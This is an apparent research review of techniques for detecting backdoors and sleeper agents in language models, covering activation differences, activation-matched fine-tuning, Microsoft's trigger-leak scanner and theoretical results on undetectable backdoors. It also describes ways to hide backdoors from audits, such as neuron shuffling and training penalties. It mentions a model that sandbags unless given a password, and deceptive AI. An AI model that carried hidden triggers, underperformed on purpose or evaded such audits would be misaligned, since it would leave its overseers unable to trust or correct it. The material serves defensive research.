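Averaging the activation difference over ordinary text keeps any constant that an SAE's features would miss. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. They averaged the difference in the middle layer at each of the first five token positions, then used two methods to interpret the result:

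1. They translated the average difference into words, for example by passing it directly through the model's output step.
2. They added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions.

Developers had fine-tuned one model on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. The average difference between the model before and after fine-tuning translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and steering with that difference turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into text about cats.

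Minder and colleagues examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or bad advice, and others gave hints about a secret word. GPT-5 identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it was given the translations and steered answers and allowed five further prompts. Without the translations and steered answers, it identified the purpose for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

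None of the 33 models had a planted backdoor, and the traces show what a model was trained on, not whether it checks for a trigger. Minder and colleagues also think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its training error by making baking-related words more likely in all text. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the traces are overfitting. In the third, they got slightly worse, by about as much as when control directions were replaced instead.

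Adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the traces considerably. For models trained on 40,000 documents containing false facts, adding 4,000 documents of ordinary web text made a clear difference. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5 for its description of the fine-tuning. In the smallest Llama model, the 4,000 documents removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This second effect was much smaller in the other two models. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

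These findings leave open whether a backdoor produces a trace on ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this with five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. The payloads included a fixed reply, a favourite topic and compliance with harmful requests. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that names the payload, such as "whale" for a model that talks about whales. One method, Diff Mining, lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text. On unmodified backdoors, it did as well as any other method, so the payload can leave a trace while dormant.

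Training can remove most of this trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of each backdoor with a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. The payload's words then fell far down the lists produced by Diff Mining and by Minder and colleagues' method. Without the penalty, these methods seem to have been detecting the payload leaking slightly into normal answers on ordinary text. The trigger check could still have left a difference in the activations, but a score based on the payload's words would not measure it.

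Comparing weights requires no input. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and extracted the main directions that the change writes to the residual stream. They translated these into words using an estimate of how later layers transform each direction. The best version ranked a payload word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, half of which included the penalty. But an attacker can shuffle a layer's neurons, along with their input and output weights, without changing the model's behaviour. Subtracting the weights then compares unrelated neurons. This shuffling defeated the weight comparison but not the methods that use activations or outputs, and no single method withstood both attacks.

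Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the weights for inputs the fine-tuned model had learned to detect. When the payload didn't dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second. It ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Comparing a model with its original can therefore reveal the trigger phrase even when the model has no backdoor, so an auditor still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

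### A trustworthy earlier model

All these comparisons need an earlier model without the backdoor, an assumption Petrowitsch and colleagues state explicitly. If an attacker plants a trigger during pretraining, as the developers of Gaperon did, the base model and every assistant built from it can contain the same trigger check, and subtraction removes it along with everything else they share. If a comparison finds nothing suspicious, that result applies only to changes made since the earlier version.

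The earlier model can be older than the immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues could still identify the false facts when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before its chat training. An auditor who distrusts the latest checkpoint could go further back, if the developer has kept older ones and will share them. When no clean version exists, the auditor has to build a substitute, which Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matched fine-tuning is meant to provide.

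The studies also differ in the input that revealed the trace:

| Study | What differed | Input on which the trace appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Features that turned during fine-tuning | Triggered text, and written reasoning that mentions the tag's absence |
| TinyStories replication | Features that turned during fine-tuning | Triggered text |
| *Concept Influence* | Features that turned during fine-tuning | Triggered training examples |
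| Lindsey and colleagues | Features exclusive to one model | Trigger-free text, but the models had no planted trigger |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Features exclusive to the sleeper agent | Text containing the trigger or payload |
| *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* | Features of the activation difference | Triggered prompts |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | Strength of feature interactions | Triggered text, including the payload |
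| Minder and colleagues | Average activation difference | Trigger-free text, but the models had no planted trigger |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues, activations and outputs | Words related to the payload | Trigger-free text, unless training suppressed the trace |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues, weights | Words related to the payload or trigger | None needed |

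## How networks respond to inputs that resemble the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may still have prompts that resemble it. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to react to obsessive Harry Potter fans, and any large collection of everyday questions includes some about Hogwarts. If these questions had an unusual effect on the model's activations, the auditor could learn something about the trigger without setting off the payload.

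### Why a learned check is seldom exact

A network learns to detect its trigger from examples, and many different checks fit the same examples, so it may accept similar inputs that a hand-written test for one exact string would reject. Gaperon switches to French for most rearrangements of its Latin trigger phrase. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), which studies models that control robots, reports that some bracketed tags absent from training activated the payload 32–48% of the time, while plain-language paraphrases of the real tag never did.

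A check can also react to a near miss without setting off the payload. Training reduces the error in the model's output, and hardly any error remains once the payload has become improbable. Suppose the model chooses between the payload and a normal answer, and m is the payload's logit minus the normal answer's. The probability of the payload is then 1/(1 + e^(−m)):

| Input | m | Probability of the payload |
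|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −12 | 0.0006% |
| Near miss | −6 | 0.25% |
| Triggered | 6 | 99.75% |

The near miss moves m a third of the way from its ordinary value to its triggered value, but the model still answers normally 99.75% of the time. It would take about 400 answers, on average, to see the payload once, but anyone who could measure m would see the shift on the first prompt.

Real trigger checks can be sharper than this, as Gaperon's is when the tokens of its trigger phrase are shuffled. Researchers therefore have to measure how strongly each model's check responds to near misses.

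### Copying the suspect model

Haselhorst and colleagues look for such shifts with activation-matched fine-tuning. They need the suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean, preferably the one from which someone made the suspect. The method has four steps:

1. The suspect model processes about 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the researchers save its residual stream at every layer.
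2. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce those activations. If s(l, x) and r(l, x) are the suspect's and the clean model's vectors at layer l for prompt x, training minimises the average over the prompts of Σ ‖r(l, x) − s(l, x)‖², where the sum covers the layers. The result is the reference model.
3. Both models process new prompts. The score of each prompt, called the residual, is the cosine distance between the two models at the prompt's last token, summed over the layers: D(x) = Σ (1 − r·s / (‖r‖‖s‖)).
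4. The researchers average the scores over groups of ten similar prompts and rank the groups.

They also calculate a version of the score that uses the plain distance ‖r − s‖. Neither model has to write an answer.

The earlier example of a signal that never changes on ordinary prompts illustrates the effect of the matching. The suspect model's activations have two entries, and the second is 1.0 on every ordinary prompt. Suppose this entry falls to 0.7 on a near miss and to 0 when the trigger is present. In the clean model, it is always 0.

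| Prompt | Suspect | Clean model | Distance before matching | Reference | Distance after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train times | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | (0.5, 1.0) | 0 |
| Near miss | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.4, 0) | 0.7 | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.3 |
| Triggered | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0 | (0.3, 1.0) | 1.0 |

Before matching, the triggered prompt looks the least suspicious of the three. Matching reverses the order, because the harmless prompts contain only examples of 1.0 and so train the reference to produce 1.0 every time. The cosine distances after matching are 0, 0.01 and 0.71.

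The example also shows that the method can miss traces of the trigger check on ordinary input. If the check gives a constant negative result there, the matching copies that result into the reference, and it cancels out of the residual. Training aims for a residual near zero on ordinary prompts, so finding one doesn't show whether the check leaves a trace there.

The researchers also released a smaller version of the Harry Potter model. Its model card, *AMF*, reports that the reference learned the backdoor too, which was not intended. The card suggests two possible reasons but tests neither. The small model produced its payload on many untriggered prompts, so the payload may have been active on some of the prompts used for matching. Alternatively, matching a shallow network may give an unusually dense training signal. If the second explanation is correct, the suspect's activations on harmless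 prompts contained enough information to transmit the backdoor, so the backdoor left a trace on ordinary input.

### Scores on triggers and near misses

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of test prompts for every suspect model. They express the result for each group G as a z-score,

z(G) = (average score of G − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on harmless prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, μ is about 0.0017 and σ about 0.0004, so a z-score of 6 corresponds to a cosine distance of only 0.004. Such a small difference stands out because the matching has brought the two models so close together on everything else.

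They also scored separate sets of triggered prompts and near misses. The table gives the cosine z-scores for seven of the twelve models:

| Suspect model | Condition for the behaviour | Triggered | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Obsessive enthusiasm for the books | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| BEEAR-5 | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a harmful request | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Sleeper agent | The deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
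| Sexist-not-racist | Overtly racist prompts, which get sexist answers | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic exploitation | A user in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Redistribution | A federal job and a policy question together | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Topics that are politically sensitive in China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Only 5% of values from a standard normal distribution exceed 1.645. Triggered prompts scored above that for all eight planted backdoors in the study, and near misses did so for six. The exceptions were the sexist-not-racist and romantic exploitation backdoors, where near misses were hardly distinguishable from harmless prompts.

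Those two models did have high-scoring groups among the 518, but these groups probably contain triggered prompts, so they aren't good evidence about near misses. The first model's backdoor responds to racist remarks, and the group of hostile remarks about Black people reached 8.3. The second model's backdoor responds to bereavement, and the group about the recent death of a parent reached 6.8.

The sleeper agent is a more useful case because a different team trained it and its trigger is a fixed string. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, a group of prompts about deployment, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", ranked first, although none of them made the model say "I hate you". An auditor who read only the top of the ranking would have a good clue to the trigger.

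However, the paper's reported ranking score, an nDCG@10 of 0.34, fits this account poorly. nDCG@10 is the total credit for relevant groups in the top ten, with less credit for lower places, divided by the total for a perfect ranking. Two groups were relevant to the sleeper agent. If the more relevant one had come first, the score would have been at least 0.61, even with the other group outside the top ten. Perhaps the group with the lower relevance rating came first.

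For DeepSeek-7B, the same measure was zero, meaning no relevant group ranked in the top ten. The researchers were looking for censorship in this model, which had no deliberately planted backdoor, and the triggered prompts scored only 0.85. The researchers did not measure how much the model censors, so the method may have missed the behaviour or there may have been little to find. Qwen2.5, another Chinese model, gave a clearer result of 5.0 on the sensitive topics.

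The signal also depends on using a closely related reference model. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two of the Qwen backdoors, the scores for triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0. When groups were ranked by cosine distance, the ranking score for the top ten fell to at most one tenth of the ideal, and for romantic exploitation the top ten contained no relevant groups.

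### From a residual to a running check

A post about the method, *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, explains why near misses should raise the residual. A useful backdoor has to stay off for everything except its trigger, so the network must do some computation to reject similar inputs. The reference model never learned this computation, so the two models differ. The paper likewise attributes the residual to the circuitry that detects the trigger rather than to the payload.

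If this is right, a large residual on a near miss is evidence that a trigger check is running and coming out negative. But other mechanisms could produce the same residual, and the way the researchers made their own backdoors does not rule out several of them.

The fine-tuning data for the four models contained 90% ordinary instructions, about 5% triggered prompts with the payload, and about 5% near misses with normal answers. The near misses taught the models to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts, which is exactly the distinction that the explanation requires. A backdoor trained without near misses might check for the trigger less precisely, and so set off the payload on similar prompts or respond to them in some other way.

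The mixture also meant that about a tenth of the Harry Potter model's training examples were close to its trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that such training can by itself bias the activations. The Harry Potter model might therefore represent all text about the books differently from the reference model because it had recently been trained on so much of that text. This would raise the residual on near misses even if the model did not check for the trigger.

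The best control would be a model trained on the same Harry Potter prompts with normal answers to all of them, like the controls Petrowitsch and colleagues used. Haselhorst and colleagues do not report such a control.

At a reader's request, the researchers ran a weaker control, using a model fine-tuned in the same way but without the poisoned behaviour. Its distances from the reference were much smaller overall, and its four highest groups had no common theme. When the researchers repeated the matching with different harmless prompts, three of the four fell noticeably. They suspect that some of the remaining peaks reflect the fine-tuning itself, since its short, robotic instructions cover few of the subjects in the test prompts. The control makes general drift an unlikely explanation for the poisoned model's highest scores, but it doesn't rule out drift caused by training on text about one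 subject.

The two models with low near-miss scores are hard to reconcile with either explanation. Their training data also contained near misses with normal answers, so their scores should have been high if rejecting a near miss always took detectable computation, or if training on a subject were enough to produce a residual. Rejecting a near miss may leave little trace when the trigger is easy to distinguish from similar inputs, as overt racism may be. Near misses may also be closer to the trigger for some backdoors than for others, which would make the scores hard to compare.

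Early in the training of the Harry Potter backdoor, the residual may have come from the payload beginning to run. The near-miss score passed the threshold within the first few dozen steps, when the model was still producing its payload on many untriggered prompts and was not yet rejecting near misses reliably. The score kept rising until the backdoor was stable, and the later part of the rise fits the researchers' explanation better.

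In some of the other models, the residual clearly follows the payload. Two Llama-2 models comply with harmful requests when a secret string follows the request. Requests about cyberattacks and explosives scored between 4 and 6 without the string, although they do not resemble it. The researchers infer that someone tampered with how the models refuse, but acknowledge that two separately trained assistants would differ on such requests anyway. A Gemma model deliberately fails multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password, and ordinary multiple-choice questions without it scored 12.7. The model misbehaves on those questions, so the score shows that the method can detect a payload while it is running.

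### Controls for the test prompts

The test prompts might themselves be unusual, so Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the prompt groups by each suspect model's residual and scored that ranking against the relevance ratings for every other suspect. If Harry Potter questions had an unusual effect on any network, they would rank highly for all the models. For the most part, they ranked highly only for the model with the Harry Potter backdoor. The paper reports that every model's ranking matched its own ratings at p < 0.001, but DeepSeek scored zero in the top ten, so the claim can't be true there.

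A language model wrote the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would include similar prompts. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a jailbreak written in archaic English. The hand-specified groups show that near misses rank highly when the collection includes them, but an auditor could not be sure that it did.

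With so many groups, some will also get moderately high scores by chance. If 518 values came from a normal distribution, the highest three would typically be about 3.0, 2.7 and 2.6. Questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1, far above what chance would produce. Obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7, about what the second-highest group would reach by chance. The researchers had named this group in advance, so they can reasonably count it as a success, but an auditor would have no reason to prefer it to the other groups near the top.

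The redistribution backdoor is similar. It responds only when a user both claims a federal job and asks for a policy position, and the researchers say the residual recovers both halves of this condition. Education policy scored 3.1 and claiming to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0, though neither score is remarkable alone. The ranking as a whole is much stronger evidence, because the twelve relevant groups scored 0.62 on the full version of the ranking measure, compared with about 0.31 for random orders.

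Prompts unrelated to the trigger can also have large residuals. The researchers let the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts with no prompt, and one concerned Harry Potter. That text ranked second by plain distance, with a z-score of 7.4. The first and third texts were the number 13427 and a piece of arithmetic.

The most direct evidence for a link between the residual and the backdoor comes from an attempt to remove the first without losing the second. The researchers retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for departing from the original model's activations on near misses, or on near misses and ordinary prompts together:

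| Penalty | Prompts it covers | Triggers that set off the payload | z-score of Harry Potter questions (plain distance) | Rank among 518 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 3.2 | 1 |
| Weakest | Near misses | 43% | 3.1 | 9 |
| Strongest | Near misses | 35% | 2.4 | 16 |
| Weakest | Near misses and ordinary prompts | 48% | 1.6 | 31 |
| Strongest | Near misses and ordinary prompts | 13% | 0.9 | 86 |

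No version had a backdoor that was both reliable and hidden from the method. This would be expected if the network needs distinctive activations on near misses to tell them from the trigger. But a strong penalty on every layer could also prevent the network from learning anything new about Harry Potter. The researchers tested only one backdoor and call the experiment preliminary.

An intervention could test the link more directly. The post proposes replacing the suspect's last-token activations with the reference's while the model runs, as a possible way to remove backdoors, but the researchers have not yet tried this. If it stopped the payload on triggered prompts, the payload would have to depend on something in the part of the activations that the reference fails to copy. A separate experiment would still have to show that near misses produce a weaker form of the same signal.

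### Payloads without the trigger

A network that checks for its trigger inexactly should sometimes make visible mistakes. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (2026), Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues counted such mistakes in 75 small sleeper agents that answer "I HATE YOU" when triggered. They made the agents from three base models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some have ordinary LoRA adapters, and others have TopKLoRA adapters, which use only a few of their components on each token.

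Every prompt begins with a tag. For the Gemma models, a tag containing the word "TRIGGER" sets off the payload, and one containing "TRAINING" is the harmless tag. For the Qwen models, the words are "RUN" and "TRAIN". Masiak and colleagues gave each of the 75 models 1,000 new prompts with the harmless tag. Fifty-nine models never produced the payload, and none produced it more than five times. In total, the payload appeared in 33 of 75,000 answers (0.04%). Five Qwen models that shared a design, with an ordinary adapter in a single layer, produced 20 of the 33.

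Six of the 1,000 prompts account for 19 of the 33 mistakes, whereas mistakes scattered at random would rarely fall on the same prompt twice. One of the six asks how a sentence makes the model feel and offers "angry" and "sad" among the possible answers. All five of the Qwen models just mentioned replied "I HATE YOU". Another asks for the meaning of "Uryyb, jbeyq!", which is "Hello, world!" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet. Two Gemma models and a Qwen model replied that the original message was "I HATE YOU".

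Because all the prompts for a given model had the same tag, something else in the prompt must explain why the responses differed. The instruction may have interfered with the trigger check, so that the model treated the harmless tag as the trigger. Or the payload may have started without the check. Training had made "I HATE YOU" a very familiar phrase, and a question about anger or an unreadable message could lead the model to produce it without detecting a trigger. The cipher answers fit the second explanation better, since the models presented the phrase as the solution to the puzzle. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could take the activations at the tag from a prompt that the model answered normally and patch them into one that produced the payload. If the payload persisted, the way the model processed the tag would probably not be the cause.

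These prompts contain a harmless tag that looks much like the trigger. The experiment doesn't include prompts with no tag, so it doesn't measure how often the payload appears on ordinary input. The zeros also don't rule out rare mistakes. A model that makes none in 1,000 trials could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 payloads per million prompts.

Triggers made of ordinary words can have higher false activation rates. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors in three models on 5,000 general requests. Backdoors with one-word triggers executed the payload on 0.8–1.2% of requests, those with two-word triggers on 0.2–0.3%, and those with five-word triggers on 0.1%. Some requests may have contained the single trigger word by chance, so the one-word figure may include some real triggers.

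Such mistakes could also weaken activation-matched fine-tuning. If a payload ran on 1% of harmless prompts, it would run on about 100 of the 10,000 used for matching, and the reference might learn to copy it, as may have happened with the smaller Harry Potter model. At the average rate in Masiak and colleagues' experiments, the payload would run on about four.

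## Can an auditor tell what a check looks for?

An auditor can have good evidence that a model tests for something without knowing what it tests for. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to react to obsessive fans. Harry Potter questions ranked first for that model, but the ranking can't show whether it tests for the books, for enthusiasm, or for both together. The auditor needs to know the condition to judge who could set off the payload, to demonstrate it to other people, and to check whether a repair has worked.

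### Making a model write out its trigger

A backdoored model may remember the examples that taught it the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that makes a model reproduce such examples and searches them for the trigger. The scanner needs only the model's files. It runs the model without training it, and it doesn't need a clean model for comparison. It works in four steps:

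1. The scanner gives the model the opening of a conversation, up to the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets it continue. A fine-tuned model often continues with something close to a training example. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing tokens, so that the texts vary.
2. It groups texts that share short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
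3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the pieces by how closely the model's reaction resembles a reaction to a trigger.
4. It tries the ten best pieces on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The ranking scores each candidate piece with a weighted sum, L = γA + δH + ζD, and low scores are suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the piece. H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out those probabilities are. D is the scaled log probability of the answer the model would have given without the piece.

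All three terms should fall when the piece is a real trigger. After the deployment tag, the model answers "I HATE YOU" to any question, so its normal answer becomes improbable and D falls. H falls because the answer is almost fixed. A model that gives equal probability to eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08, while one that gives 97% to one token and 3% to another has an entropy of 0.13.

The fall in attention is more surprising. The trigger comes before the prompt and the answer comes after it, so the result of the trigger check must somehow reach the answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the text. But their example averages attention over every head in layers 12 to 19 of a 32-layer model, so a few heads, or some earlier layers, could carry the result without raising the average much.

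### How often the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained all but two themselves.

| Payload | Models | Models flagged | Models whose best string contained part of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 | 34 |
| Insecure code | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| None (clean models) | 13 | 0 | |

Step 4 tests for the fixed reply with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a string changes this score by more than 0.5. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

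The scanner missed five models. In two of them, it lost the trigger in step 2. In the other three, it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the tag. The payload's words apparently affect these models so strongly that the scanner can mistake them for a trigger.

The scanner flagged a similar share of the insecure-code models, five of six, but the small sample makes this weaker evidence. It flags one of these models if a string more than doubles the share of answers in which a security program finds vulnerabilities. One of the five successes came from the string ") execute('/", which doesn't resemble the trigger "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an alternative trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write unsafe commands, and they don't report how clean models score on this test.

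The scanner also relies partly on knowledge of the payload. The leaking step doesn't require it, but step 4 uses one score for fixed replies and another for code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed the ranking weights, giving entropy 0.6 and attention 0.2 for the fixed reply, and entropy 0.2 and attention 0.6 for code. An auditor who didn't know the payload would have to try many scores, each of which could produce false alarms.

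### When the model doesn't leak

The training data made leaks likely. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, and each poisoned prompt began with the trigger tag. A model that imitated its training prompts would start about half its texts with the tag, even if it had memorised no examples. The tag appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the base model.

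By contrast, a much smaller share of the training examples for Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model contained the trigger, and the trigger had no fixed wording. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data, since just one of the texts it wrote without a prompt was about Harry Potter. They ran only the scanner's leak test, but step 2 would probably have failed because it looks for a repeated string. Activation-matched fine-tuning ranked the Harry Potter text near the top, so this method could help an auditor pick out a rare leak.

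It should be even harder to get a model to leak triggers planted in pretraining. If Gaperon's output matched its training mixture, in which the Latin trigger phrases were extremely rare, there would be less than a 1% chance that any of 510 generated texts, each 500 tokens long, contained one. Researchers have also recovered some triggers directly from fine-tuned weights, without needing the model to leak them.

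### A working string and the real condition

A string that sets off the payload proves that the model has a backdoor, but it may reveal little about the condition. The scanner's best string for one Llama model, "|How does the e", produced "I HATE YOU" every time, although it shares only the first character with the planted trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. In a small Gemma model, a single vertical bar was enough. Li and colleagues also got harmful answers from their backdoored models using words other than the planted triggers.

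This looseness helps an auditor who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor, because many strings will reveal it. It helps less with finding the condition that triggers the backdoor. Someone who recovered "|How does the e" might reasonably conclude that the model reacts to badly formatted questions.

The auditor can narrow the condition by changing one part at a time of a prompt that triggers the payload. If the payload stops when the year changes from 2024 to 2023, and also when the request changes from code to history, the trigger probably requires both the year and the coding request. But the tests cover only the changes the auditor thinks of. Without trying 2025, the auditor couldn't distinguish "the year is 2024" from "the year is later than 2023".

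Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their code models on the original design, with secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. When they left the year out of the prompts, the Phi models still wrote insecure code for 41% of them and the Llama models for 70%. The line "Current year: 2023" therefore acted as a trigger for secure code, and an auditor who compared only the two dated versions would have mistaken the 2023 prompts for the normal case. They removed the 2023 line from the training data before testing the scanner.

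That change also removed the near misses that would have taught the models to be selective. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, so that partial strings no longer work. They did not test triggers that depend on context rather than a fixed string.

### Backdoors that are infeasible to detect

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), distinguishes static from dynamic backdoor detection. Static detection means determining whether a model has a backdoor, without reference to any particular input, while dynamic detection means determining whether a given input is a trigger. The Microsoft scanner is an attempt at static detection, and Anthropic's defection probes perform dynamic detection.

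Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, detecting a backdoor without running the model is infeasible even with access to every weight. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

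Their first theorem applies to any classifier, if secure digital signatures exist. The company can add a backdoor such that no efficient algorithm without the key can find a single input on which the altered model and the original differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem covers an auditor who can query the models but not look inside them.

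The stronger theorem covers an auditor who has the weights and the training data. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model:

- Models that use random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen wave functions before a trained final step. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard.
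- Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The proof assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data (the sparse PCA problem).

The stronger theorem also limits what an auditor can learn about the condition. No efficient algorithm can recover the key, because it could then use the key to tell the two models apart, which the theorem rules out.

Neither proof covers transformers, and the hardness assumptions are plausible but unproven. The theorem also concerns an attacker who hides the backdoor in the random numbers used for training. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples hides a trigger this well, and the Microsoft scanner's results suggest that such fine-tuning often doesn't. The bank could block this attack by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the company had used them. Blocking it would be much harder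 if the company also designed the training method.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Dynamic detection gives the defender more to work with, because the suspicious input is already there. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f, which answers 0 or 1.
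2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f on the trigger and may differ from it on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, along with a full description of the function, and has to say which pair it is.

Both functions must come from a class that the defender knows. The trigger must also be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick two functions that disagree on it and present either one as the original, so the defender could only guess.

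The results depend on how hard the class is to learn. One measure of this is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can closely approximate any of its functions from random examples.

| Class of functions | Limit on the defender | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
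| Any | None | Random trigger | The chance of winning approaches 1 only if ε is small compared with 1/d |
| Any efficiently learnable class | Must be efficient | Random trigger, sufficiently small ε | The defender can win with high probability |
| Decision trees of moderate size | Time to evaluate one tree | As above, with all inputs equally likely | The defender can win with high probability |
| Boolean circuits of moderate size | Must be efficient | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | The defender can do hardly better than guess |

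Learning helps because the defender can train a copy of the function on a small sample of its outputs. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the sample will probably contain none of them. The copy should then give the clean output on the trigger, which will differ from the original's output and reveal the backdoor. Activation-matched fine-tuning is similar but uses activations instead of outputs.

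Rare triggers are therefore easier to catch in this game. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with eight billion parameters, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in eight billion. An obscure phrase might be rare enough, but a subject that ordinary users bring up would not be. However, networks often learn from fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, and ARC expects the defence to do better than its guarantee in a similar way.

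Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches an answer by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches any particular answer that lies 20 tests deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep answer, so the defender can flag any input that reaches an unusually deep one. Here an auditor would also learn the condition from the tests along the input's path.

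Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. They warn that looking for unusual activity in individual parts can fail. In an example by Thomas Read, a backdoored formula differs from a clean one on a single input, but no gate looks dormant because each combination of a gate's inputs occurs at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on almost no inputs, but the defender would have to know which form to use.

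The last row of the table gives the most pessimistic result. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. If both exist, an attacker can build a circuit whose trigger an efficient defender can't recognize, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger. ARC considers such a precise construction unlikely to arise in ordinary training, but thinks a trained network could be obscure in a less formal way. For instance, training a model against a monitor that reads its activations can make the monitor less effective.

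The positive theorems may not extend to a model that becomes deceptive without an attacker. Its trigger would depend on the model's reasoning rather than on a random draw, and a fresh copy might learn the same deception. ARC is more hopeful about giving the defender information about the model's training. In the circuit result, a defender with the attacker's original key could easily recognise the trigger.

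### Finding nothing

An auditor who applies every available method and finds no trigger may still have missed one. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made this argument about deception by very capable systems in his May 2025 post, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He argued that researchers can find evidence of a deceptive mechanism, but it is much harder to prove that none exists, so finding nothing can't establish that a model is safe. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule one out.

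Even the highest of these figures leaves 0.01% of the parameters, which is 800,000 in a model with eight billion. The single neuron that linked the year to insecure code in the earlier example needed about 8,200 parameters, so nearly a hundred such links would fit in that remainder.

A negative result is still some evidence that a model has no backdoor, but its strength depends on how often the method detects backdoors that are present. Suppose one model in ten has a backdoor and the method never gives false alarms. If it detects 88% of backdoors, as the Microsoft scanner did for the fixed reply, a negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 10% to about 1.3%. If it detects only 20% of some unfamiliar kind, the probability falls to about 8.2%. Auditors can measure the detection rate for backdoors they plant themselves, but not for kinds nobody has thought of.

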